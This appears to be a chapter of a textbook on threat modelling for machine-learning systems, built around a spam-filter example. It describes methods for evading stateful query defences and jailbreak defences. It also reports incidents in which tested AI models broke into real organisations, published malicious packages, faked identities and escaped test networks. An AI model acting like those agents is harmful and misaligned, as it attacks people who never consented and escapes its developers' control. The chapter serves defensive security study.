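The paper concludes that resistance to scams and resistance to injection are separate abilities. Results from a few models can't prove that the two are unrelated, but they show that a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other, so engineers should test for both. A filter that looks for hidden instructions may miss a plausible lie, and teaching employees about scams doesn't protect the model.

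### Controls and their limits

*Identity checks* try to establish who is making a request. An account's age and other users' endorsements are weak evidence, because an attacker can create accounts in advance and have them endorse each other. *Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a commentary on the AISI case, recommends using phishing-resistant login methods tied to a verified identity and watching for several new accounts that support the same disputed request.

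Open-source projects may be unwilling to verify every contributor's identity, since many use pseudonyms. The e-mail firm's help desk can check identity more easily, by calling the employee back on a number already in the firm's records before resetting a password. Identity checks can fail, as the face check on the Shanghai tax platform did, and a person who passes one may still be dishonest.

*Two-person approval* means that two authorised people must accept a change before it takes effect. The organisation has to choose both of them. The Lena Brandt account was a fake second reviewer, and it could have influenced a maintainer who counted opinions without checking who held them. Both reviewers also have to examine the change itself, because the second approval adds little protection if it is given only because the first reviewer approved. Many small projects have only one maintainer and can't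 use this control.

*Publisher verification* means confirming that a model comes from the organisation named on its page. A developer could have exposed the fake Privacy Filter with little effort by following the link to the model from OpenAI's website instead of using the trending list. This check doesn't help if an attacker takes over the real publisher's account. The Mir2k models would also have passed it, because they really came from Mir2k.

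*Review sampling* means rechecking a random selection of past decisions. If a supervisor rechecks a share s of the analysts' decisions, the chance that the selection includes at least one of k bad decisions is approximately

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a supervisor reviews a random 5% of decisions, the chance that they see at least one bad decision is 5% if there is one, 64% if there are 20 and more than 99.9% if there are 200. If they recognise only half of the bad decisions they see, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 falls to about 40%.

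Sampling can reveal a poisoning campaign that depends on hundreds of false labels. It is a poor defence against malware in a pull request, because one approval is enough to let the malware in. Someone has to examine each pull request before release.

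## Deployment procedures and the access they give an attacker

A *deployment procedure* is the set of routines by which an organisation releases, configures, updates, monitors and rolls back a system, including any rule that someone must approve each change. These routines determine much of what an attacker knows and can do. Suppose the e-mail firm writes each message's score into a hidden header so that customers can sort their mail. A spammer who opens an account and sends test messages to it can read every score, whereas without the header the spammer would see only whether each message arrived. When Ilyas and colleagues hid the scores in their experiments, the attacker needed more than 200 times as many queries, so removing the header could greatly increase the number of test messages a spammer needs.

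Other deployment settings also affect what an attacker can do. A limit on messages per account restricts how many guesses a spammer gets, and file permissions control who can copy the model. The retraining schedule determines how soon false reports affect the filter, and the update schedule determines how long a known flaw remains unfixed.

### What outsiders can reach in practice

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI about the access their systems give to outsiders. They recruited from April to July 2023 through Twitter, LinkedIn, personal contacts and online groups for AI practitioners. They did not pay participants, and they excluded people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Of the participants, 201 answered every question.

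The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. Participants picked one of their projects and reported whether third parties could access its training data, parameters, inputs and outputs.

| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Not open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but kept the training data and parameters closed. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to any of the four. Only 4.1% of participants reported the access needed for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. Some participants skipped questions, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

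Participants who knew more about security didn't give outsiders significantly less access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model, application or industry may matter more. If so, many companies decide what an attacker can do while thinking mainly about their customers.

### The mismatch with research

Much research assumes more access to training data than these practitioners reported. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. In the survey, 30.3% of participants used no data from public sources and 20.4% took less than 10% of their data from them. Grosse and colleagues estimate that under 10.7% took 10–30%.

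The last figure should be read with caution because the questionnaire offered no answer between 15% and 25%. The public share is also only a rough guide to what an attacker could alter, because an attacker rarely controls every public source but may reach private data through a customer's account. The fixed-count experiments suggest that a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough for an attack, so a project with a small public share may still be vulnerable.

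Survey respondents also reported how many outputs a third party could request during the model's lifetime. The next table compares their answers with the number of queries that published attacks need.

| Number of queries | Participants who allow it | Black-box evasion papers that need it | Model-stealing papers that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
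| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on query budgets that are rare in practice. This mismatch matters less than it appears from the table, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. When the rows are added up, an attack that needs 100,000 queries could run against about 17% of the systems, and one that needs 100 against about 29%. An attack that needs only a handful could also reach many of the systems in the "fewer than 100" row.

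Some systems in the "none" row may also be exposed to such an attack, because the published questionnaire has no "none" option for this question. Its lowest answer is "fewer than 10".

The participants chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent the industry. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample. Most participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and all read English. People who care about security may also have been more willing to answer. The questionnaire's instructions suggested that participants with several projects choose their favourite, which may not be the most exposed.

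Whether a project appears closed also depends on who counts as an outsider. Grosse and colleagues count clients as part of the company, so a project that only paying customers can use may appear closed. Under that definition, the e-mail firm could truthfully report that third parties can't reach its training data, even though any spammer who opens an account can add labels to it.

### Query limits on cloud services

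Even where a company allows enough queries, an attack that works in a laboratory may fail on a service. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, argue that several common mistakes make published attacks look more effective than they are. A fuller account of their experiments, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), describes three of these mistakes:

- Researchers add the perturbation to the raw image, but a user often sends a compressed JPEG, and the compression can remove part of the perturbation.
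- Researchers alter the image after shrinking it to the model's input size, which an outsider doesn't know.
- Some attacks send pixel values below 0 or above 255, which a real service rejects.

Wu and colleagues ran three attacks on 1,000 images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. They attacked a model on their own computer and an image classification service they had built and hosted on Microsoft's cloud. Two of the attacks succeeded less often against the service than against the local model. The third succeeded on only about 5% of images in either setting. The result shows how compression and resizing hinder an attack, but it doesn't measure a commercial provider's defences, because the service was their own.

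Response times also slow an attacker. A cloud service typically takes half a second to two seconds to answer, so 1,000 queries sent one after another take 8 to 33 minutes. An attacker can save time by sending several at once, because providers spread requests over many machines. Google Cloud Vision answered a single query in 0.45 seconds and 20 simultaneous queries in 1.12 seconds. Imagga, another image service, took 1.7 seconds for one query and about 22 seconds for 20, so sending them together saved only about a third of the time. A provider can slow an attack by limiting simultaneous requests from each customer, although an attacker with several accounts can get round that limit.

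Other attacks on commercial services needed only a few queries per image. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 substitute models to prepare altered images and tested the images on Google Cloud Vision. It changed the top label on 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries each. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates above 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per image.

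These figures are consistent with the results of Wu and colleagues, who tested attacks that search by querying the target. An attacker with substitute models searches on those models instead. The Google test also used a generous measure of success, which counted any change of the top label, even to a near-synonym. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suri and Suya examined more than 164 attacks and found that researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. An engineer should therefore compare those assumptions before comparing success rates.

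A limit of 100 test messages a day at the e-mail firm would hinder a spammer who changes one word at a time and watches the result, but it would hardly affect one who trains a substitute filter on public spam collections and sends only the three most promising drafts.

### Defences that remember earlier queries

An attacker who estimates a gradient has to send many nearly identical inputs. A *stateful defence* stores a compact description of each query, and if a new query is too similar to earlier ones, it rejects the query or bans the account. Some of these defences keep a separate history for each account, which an attacker can avoid by opening more accounts. Blacklight, one of the best known, compares each query with earlier ones from all accounts. In its inventors' tests, none of the standard attacks succeeded.

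Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, realised that each rejection tells the attacker something about the defence. Their method has two stages:

1. The attacker sends copies of an image with different amounts of noise and sees which ones the service rejects. If it accepts noise of size 0.04 and rejects 0.02, the attacker tries 0.03, and continues until they find roughly the smallest change that usually gets through.
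2. The attacker runs an ordinary black-box attack with changes of at least that size. Whenever the service rejects a query, the attacker draws another at random.

Feng and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks and tested them on four stateful defences. With a budget of 100,000 queries, the success rate of the best attacks rose from almost zero to nearly 100% against every defence. The extra queries would have cost between $1 and $18 at the prices of online services. Changing the defences' settings didn't stop the attacks.

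Later defences examine whole sequences of queries. The defence in *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack produces a tree, because the attacker tries many variations of one image, moves to a better image and tries variations of that. Ordinary customers' queries don't form this pattern. In the paper's tests, the attack by Feng and colleagues succeeded 4.08% of the time against this defence, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. The defence wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless queries, which would be 400 a day for a service that receives a million.

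Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also use the model's scores to detect attacks. An attacker chooses each image according to the last score, so the scores in an attack depend on earlier ones. A surveillance camera also sends many similar images, but it doesn't choose them this way. Their defence detected up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate of at most 6%, and it withstood the 2023 method. They also found a new way past Blacklight. Its quick comparison of images only approximates their similarity, so an attacker can make two similar images look different to it without much probing.

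These results come from the teams that built the two newer defences. Blacklight also looked very strong until other researchers designed an attack against it, so the results need independent testing. Either defence gets little information from an attacker who prepares the input on a substitute model and sends it once or twice.

The e-mail firm's similarity check would also flag legitimate newsletters, because thousands of customers receive nearly identical copies. The firm would have to exempt known senders, and a spammer who took over one of their accounts would be exempt too.

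### Public storage and leaked keys

Query limits do not help if an attacker can download the model. MITRE's catalogue includes a 2020 case at Clearview AI, which makes a face recognition tool that police forces use to search public photographs. The company kept its code on a password-protected server but had configured the server to let anyone register. An outside researcher registered and found source code, working credentials and keys to the company's cloud storage, which held about 70,000 video samples and copies of its apps.

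Before this discovery, a Clearview engineer answering a questionnaire like the one Grosse and colleagues used would probably have described the data as closed. Practitioners can report only the access they know about, and Grosse and colleagues accept that the real exposure may be higher.

MITRE warns that someone with access to training data could make a deployed model misclassify faces. The attacker would need a key that allowed writing as well as reading, and the company would have to train on the altered files. A company can limit the damage from a leak by giving each program a separate key with only the permissions it needs. It should also keep keys out of its code. If a key does get into the code, the company has to cancel it and issue a new one, because code servers keep earlier versions even after the key is deleted from the current one.

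### Release approval and threshold changes

Approval protects a system only if the system runs the approved version. The e-mail firm's engineer tests a new model on a fixed set of messages, but another program may then compress the model or load it with different settings. The firm can prevent this by recording the hash of the complete package it tested, including the model, code and score limits, and having the server refuse to run any package with a different hash.

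Restarting a system after an incident also needs approval. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet a day after the company restarted its tests. Whoever approves a restart should ask for evidence that the fixes closed the route the attacker used, and look for similar routes.

Changing a threshold can have as much effect as releasing a new model, yet the engineer on duty can do it alone. Suppose that, out of 10,000 spam messages, 200 score below 0.4 and another 500 score between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the threshold for automatic delivery from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of spam messages delivered from 200 to 700, even though the model and its test results stay the same.

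An attacker might get a firm to loosen its mail filter's limits by using many accounts to complain that the filter is holding wanted mail. The firm could require a second approval for large changes and make emergency changes expire after a day. It should also rerun its tests at the new limits, because the error rates measured at the old limits no longer apply.

### Automatic retraining

Retraining gives outsiders some influence over the next model, and the Tay chatbot is the clearest documented failure.

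The e-mail firm retrains weekly and tests each version, so it has a chance to stop a bad one. But a regular schedule also helps a patient attacker, who can submit false reports, wait for the new model and send test messages to see whether the reports worked. If they didn't, the attacker can try different ones the following week. The firm could hold new reports for a random number of weeks before using them, which would make it harder for the attacker to link a change in the filter to a particular set of reports. However, the filter would then adapt more slowly to new kinds of spam.

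### Monitoring

Monitoring often misses attacks because staff watch totals. Suppose the firm blocks about 400,000 messages a day and the number normally varies by 2%, or 8,000. A fraudster who gets 200 scams through the filter won't cause a visible change. A better alarm would go off when a group of similar messages scores just below the delivery limit, particularly if earlier versions scored just above it.

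Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers varied widely around 50, so the researchers excluded the question from their analysis. The survey therefore provides no evidence that companies would notice the attacks it covers.

Logs can also help an attacker, as they helped the researchers who got past Cylance's malware detector. The e-mail firm's logs may contain customers' messages and their exact scores, so a stolen copy would reveal private mail and provide training data for a substitute filter. The firm should restrict access to the logs, delete them on a schedule and keep them where an intruder on the scoring server can't alter them.

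### Rollback

Engineers have to save the model, score limits, code and settings together and practise restoring them, because restoring only last week's model leaves the rest of the system unchanged. If the new model gives lower scores than the old one, the firm will have lowered its score limits to match. Using the old model with the new limits would then hold or block wanted mail.

A rollback can also bring back a flaw that the newer version fixed. An attacker who knows how to evade last week's model has a reason to make this week's look faulty, for example by organising complaints. Before a rollback, the engineer should check which security fixes it would undo. A rollback doesn't revoke a stolen key, so an intruder can still use it after the engineer restores the old version.

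### Tests in which the system attacks outsiders

Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations are a hard case for a threat model, because the system under test acted as the attacker. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Mythos 5 also published a malicious PyPI package that ran on 15 systems.

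A company usually treats its own model as something to protect from outside attackers. In a hacking test, however, the company gives the model tools and tells it to break into something, so a configuration mistake can expose people who never agreed to take part. If the model attacks the wrong targets, its goal as an attacker is difficult to state, because it is still carrying out the task its developer set. Its capabilities are much easier to list, because the tester supplied the tools, accounts and network connection.

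The threat model for such a test should include outside organisations among the things to protect. Before the test, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds. During the test, a separate machine that the model can't control should record all network traffic and cut the connection if anything leaves the permitted network. This monitoring is needed because a model may find its own way out after the initial check, as OpenAI's agents did.

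## What attacks cost and how likely they are

The e-mail firm can't afford every safeguard. If it spends its budget on making the filter robust to altered messages, it can't also hire more analysts. To choose, the firm has to estimate how likely each attack is and how much damage it would do.

The likelihood of an attack depends partly on the attacker's work factor, which includes fees, computing time, skill, working days and the risk of arrest. An attacker who wants money will usually go ahead only if the expected gain outweighs these.

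*Expected loss* is the probability of an attack over some period multiplied by the damage it would do. If a firm puts the chance of a serious fraud next year at 10% and the damage at $300,000, the expected loss is $30,000. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth up to $15,000 a year.

The attacker's gain can differ greatly from the defender's loss. A spammer might earn $500 from a campaign that costs a firm a customer worth $50,000. Estimating the attacker's gain helps the firm judge whether anyone would bother to attack, and estimating its own loss helps it decide how much to spend on prevention.

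### How phishers evade a commercial detector

If attackers prefer the easiest method that works, few should compute the gradients that much research assumes they use. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of such calculations in real attacks. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

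The researchers then studied a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to examine pictures of web pages. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest merely looked unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

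The phishers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, sometimes several on the same page, and none of these tricks requires computing a gradient. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped something on 20. On others they left out the logo or the name. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues write that they "cannot make such claims with certainty", because one can't tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. Their slides for a 2023 conference say of whether real attackers compute gradients, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample also contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it excluded any page the detector confidently accepted as legitimate. The study is good evidence that simple tricks cause problems for a commercial detector, but weaker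 evidence that attackers use nothing else.

Later papers have repeated the claim without retesting it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about systems that detect network intruders, relies on Apruzzese's work for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds the plausible explanation that outsiders normally can't query such systems.

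An attacker can search systematically without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one at each step.

### Facebook's four layers

Real systems can also make an attack more expensive without making any model more robust. One of the co-authors of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* worked at Meta, and the paper describes how Facebook filters spam in four layers:

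1. **Automation:** is a program performing the action?
2. **Access:** did the user obtain the account or permission legitimately?
3. **Activity:** does the account behave like an ordinary user's, for example in how fast it posts?
4. **Application:** does the post contain forbidden material, such as nudity or hate speech?

Researchers usually attack the kind of model found in the fourth layer, but a spammer has to get past the first three as well. Unlike in the malware detector, one layer's approval can't override another's rejection, and the design avoids the flaw Evtimov and colleagues found in code that combined several models badly.

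A spammer whose post is blocked usually can't tell which layer blocked it. Suppose the spammer has ten tricks for each of four layers, and only one works on each layer. If Facebook revealed which layer had blocked a post, the spammer could get past the layers one at a time in at most 40 attempts. Without that information, the spammer may have to try as many as 10,000 combinations. Facebook may also respond differently to identical posts, which makes the search even harder.

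The paper doesn't report how much spam each layer stops, so readers can't use Facebook's system to estimate how much a layer would help elsewhere. But it shows why the number of queries needed to fool an isolated model may greatly understate the work needed to fool a whole system.

### Queries and working time

Query counts can also be misleading when the attacker's main expense is skilled labour. In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could submit any page and see each detector's score. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

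The winners' attack used the fewest queries, but they were two specialists from the security company Kaspersky and finished on the last day of the 42-day contest. The third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12. Multiplying calendar days by team size gives 84 person-days for the winners and 12 for the third-placed team, a ratio of seven (the paper reports eight). The comparison is rough because the winners deliberately waited to see how others were doing.

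The winners had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries. When they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred, they switched to altering the pages' code by hand, using their knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth-placed team probably automated its attack and needed little human effort. If a query costs a tenth of a cent, that team's 9,982 queries would cost about $10 and the winners' 320 would cost 32 cents, both less than the cost of an hour of a specialist's time.

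Researchers rarely count the time people spend on an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these 88, 63% used image data, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% included experiments on real systems. Just over a quarter didn't mention costs, and only three gave a cost in dollars. None of the measurements included human effort.

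### The cheapest change that works

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of a change by how long it takes. It uses a public dataset of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features with three possible values: suspicious, neutral or legitimate. A change that a phisher could make within a day, such as installing a free security certificate, counts as one unit per step, and a change that takes weeks, such as building up the site's traffic, counts as four. The quick changes matter most because, according to research the paper cites, half of phishing campaigns last less than 21 hours.

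Researchers trained four types of classifier, with accuracies between 92.7% and 96.5%, and searched for the lowest-cost set of changes that would make each one accept a phishing site. The median cost was two units for each. Between 82% and 96% of the changes affected three features, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, these were the site's certificate, the destinations of its links and the place where its forms sent data.

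The researchers explain this with a bound. If at least half of the detected sites can evade detection with a single change that costs one unit, the median cost is at most one for any classifier. A developer then has to remove the low-cost feature or make it harder to change.

Hardening one feature may not make an attack more expensive. When Allagan and colleagues made the certificate more expensive to change, the median cost for the 30-feature classifier they tested stayed at two, because the simulated attacker changed something else. They also trained four classifiers on eight features, most of them expensive to change, and did not let the attacker completely fix the expensive ones. Three of these classifiers resisted all attacks on 17–19% of the sites, but the fourth did so on none. All four were also less accurate, at 87–90%.

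The dataset is old, and the researchers chose the costs themselves. They changed features in a table without building the altered pages, so they couldn't check whether victims would still trust the pages. But the main lesson doesn't depend on the exact figures. A spammer can reword a message in minutes but needs weeks to build a good sending record, so the e-mail firm should give the sending record more weight than the wording.

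### The break-even point for a robust model

A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues offer a formula for deciding whether the protection is worth this price. It uses five quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
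- cₐ is the cost of an error caused by an attacker.

In this formula, p should include only the kind of attack that the robust model resists. Most spam doesn't count, because spammers don't alter it to exploit the model.

The formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as it makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, which is 1 − A + z. The expected cost per input is therefore:

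ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

At the break-even point, these are equal. Removing the terms that appear on both sides leaves

cₐpA = z × [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

and therefore

z = pcₐA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

A robust model is worth having if the accuracy it loses costs less than the attacks it prevents. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error. The largest acceptable loss is then 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If only 0.1% of inputs are attacks but each successful one costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss is about 8.6 points.

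The next table gives the acceptable loss, in percentage points, for other values of p and the cost ratio, with A still at 95%.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack costs 10 times more | Attack costs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

When attacks are rare, a tenfold error in the estimate of p changes the answer about tenfold. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions to limit this uncertainty. If the e-mail firm examines 3,000 random messages and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%. This works only if the person checking would recognise an attack.

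The assumption about the robust model is also optimistic, because the best CIFAR-10 model withstands only about 75% of attacks within its limit. Using that figure in the second example would reduce the acceptable loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. If half of the attackers also ignored the limit and always succeeded, the acceptable loss would fall to 3.8 points. If all of them did, the robust model would not justify any loss of accuracy.

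### Adding the cost of training

Making a model robust also costs money. If D is the extra training cost divided by the number of inputs the model will process, the break-even point becomes

z = (pcₐA − D) / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

The paper's version of this equation subtracts the cost of attacks on the robust model, which should be added. Its final result for equal costs is still correct. However, Raff and colleagues claim that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. This contradicts their own formula, in which the acceptable loss grows with A.

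By one estimate, robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. This seems high for adversarial training alone. A ten-step attack adds about ten gradient calculations for each one in ordinary training, for a total of roughly 11 times the work, although robust models may also need larger networks and more data.

Suppose the e-mail firm's filter handles 100 million messages a year, an ordinary error costs 5 cents, a successful attack costs $5 and 0.1% of messages are attacks. An extra training cost of $200,000 a year makes D 0.2 cents per message and lowers the acceptable accuracy loss from 8.6 to 5.0 points. A firm with 40 million messages a year and the same training cost shouldn't buy the robust model even if it lost no accuracy.

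### A control outside the model

The firm's third option is to keep the ordinary model and reduce the number of attacks that reach it. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a payment card or a secret key before anyone can use a model, or adding hand-written rules that are hard to get round. Frequent retraining can also help, because an attack prepared against one version may fail against the next. These measures work best if getting round them takes the attacker more money or effort than fooling the model.

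Suppose the e-mail firm can stop 80% of the attacks for $100,000 a year by removing the score from message headers and checking new accounts more carefully. Suppose also that a robust model would lose three percentage points of accuracy.

| Choice | Ordinary errors | Successful attacks | Extra cost | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | $250,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $750,000 |
| Robust model | $400,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $640,000 |
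| Ordinary model with the control | $250,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| Robust model with the control | $400,000 | $8,000 | $300,000 | $708,000 |

The robust model is better than doing nothing, but the control is better still. Once the firm has the control, too few attacks remain to justify robust training as well. The figures are invented, and a control that annoyed honest customers or stopped only 20% of attacks would look much worse. The firm should still compare all the options, because if it had compared only the two models, it would have spent $190,000 a year more than necessary.

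### Poisoning and the other ratings

Raff and colleagues also rated how much a typical company should worry about each kind of attack. A rating of "solvable" means a company can prevent most of the harm without a robust model, and "impractical" means the attacker would need too much information.

| Attack | Black-box or grey-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |
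| Model stealing and extraction of private data | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement. In the version published in 2025, Raff and colleagues kept the ratings but added that these describe an average company and that a particular company may face different risks.

The "unrealistic" rating for poisoning now looks too low for any company that takes training data from strangers. Raff and colleagues argued that an attacker who has to alter a lot of data would do better to attack in another way. But the fixed-count experiments of October 2025 needed only 250 poisoned documents, and in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a large image dataset for $60 a year. Raff and colleagues also suggested going back to data from before poisoning became a public threat, but that wouldn't help a spam filter, which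 needs recent spam.

These findings show that poisoning can be cheap, but not that it is common. The firm therefore shouldn't set p at zero, but it has little evidence for any other number. A company that trains only on its own sensor readings, which no outsider can alter, could still reasonably accept the original rating.

The white-box rating is better supported, since only 4.1% of practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues reported giving outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion. But it doesn't hold for software that runs on customers' computers. Raff and colleagues' own case studies include Cylance's malware detector, which outsiders could reverse-engineer, and they call robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies there.

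Their view of model stealing depends on how much it would cost to build a similar model without stealing one. They point out that someone who wanted to copy a translation service with 100 languages would have to repeat the attack for about 5,000 language pairs, and might as well build a new service. This argument is weaker for the e-mail firm's filter, because a spammer doesn't want to sell a copy and needs only a rough substitute that predicts which messages will get through.

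### Attacks that nobody records

Low estimates of p rely heavily on the lack of recorded attacks, but the best attacks may be the least likely to be recorded. If the e-mail firm's filter gives a scam a low score and the customer never recognises it, nobody reports it. Even if the customer complains, the firm may record an ordinary filter error and never investigate how the fraudster wrote the message.

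Incident databases add further selection bias, because someone has to notice an attack, publish it and describe it in words that a later search will find. Raff and colleagues took most of their cases from MITRE's catalogue and found no example of poisoning by an attacker with black-box access, but they had excluded Tay, the best-known example.

A catalogue can also overstate how common attacks are. Security researchers have good reason to publish impressive demonstrations, so it may contain many attacks that no criminal has ever tried. The number of entries is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often real attacks happen.

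Attackers also change their methods when defences improve. If every detector could read blurred logos, some phishers would move to the next cheapest method, which might involve a calculated change to the input. An estimate of p based on last year's attacks can therefore be wrong as soon as the firm blocks the method they used.

### People against automated attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model to ignore its developer's restrictions. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence had a success rate above 90% against most of them.

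Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to defeat some of the defences. On a selected set of tasks, the people collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. With altered images, by contrast, simple programs find successful changes far better than people can. Nasr and colleagues also found gradient methods unreliable against language models and generally recommend other kinds of attack. Even an attacker with unlimited money may therefore have little reason to compute gradients for these systems.

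The 100% figure is a collective result and doesn't show how much work one attacker would need to do. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of completing a task, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.3%. The collective figure would still matter to a company whose product faces thousands of hostile users, since one of them can publish a successful method for the others to use.

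Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their results show that the defences' original success rates are a poor basis for estimating expected loss, but they don't give a work factor to use instead. Nasr and colleagues also note that filters can still block less skilled attackers, who may make up most of those a company faces.

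### The falling price of expertise

The contest winners' knowledge of web pages was expensive because few people have it. In a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern, not calculating an altered input. He also asked why a company should prioritise such attacks when many attacks that are more common already get past its detectors.

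Models with public parameters reduce part of this cost. A spammer can practise for free on the public model that the e-mail firm built its filter from, then try only the best results on the real system.

AI agents could reduce the rest, because developers already use them to build software tools. The incidents of July 2026 show that agents can find flaws, write malware and invent false identities with little human help. But they don't show what a criminal would have to pay, because the organisations running those tests supplied the computing power and had switched off or weakened safeguards that a paying customer would face.

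The cost of an attack affects which targets are worth attacking. Suppose a fraudster earns $1 on average from each scam that gets through a filter, and a specialist would need ten days at $500 a day to build a tool for evading it. The fraudster would have to get 5,000 scams through to recover the $5,000. If an agent reduced the cost to $300, 300 scams would be enough, and small firms that weren't worth attacking before would become profitable targets.

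Agents can also reduce the defender's costs, for example by checking a larger sample of messages for signs of an attack. The July incidents don't show which side will save more, but the e-mail firm can prepare by working out how its decision would change if attacks became more common. If p rose from 0.01% to 0.1% and a successful attack cost 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy would rise from 0.9 to 8.6 percentage points, before counting training costs. A robust model that the firm had rightly rejected could then be worth buying, unless a cheaper control stopped most of the new attacks.

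## Building and checking a threat model

The e-mail firm can only compare the expected losses of attacks on its list. If its engineers write the list from memory, they will probably include the attacks they have read about recently and forget others. Several published methods help engineers search for attacks more systematically.

### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A *data-flow diagram* shows a system as four kinds of element: processes that act on data, stores that hold it, flows that carry it, and external entities, such as customers, that send or receive it. Engineers usually mark the trust boundaries on the same diagram. They then examine each element using *STRIDE*, a Microsoft method named after the initials of six kinds of threat. In *STRIDE-AI*, Mauri and Damiani pair each threat with the security property it violates. The examples below apply the six threats to the e-mail firm's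 stored reports.

| Threat | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An attacker logs in as a customer and sends reports |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes stored labels |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation, or proof of who did what | An analyst denies having labelled a scam as wanted |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An intruder reads the reported messages |
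| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of reports stops the training job |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer gains an engineer's permissions through the report page |

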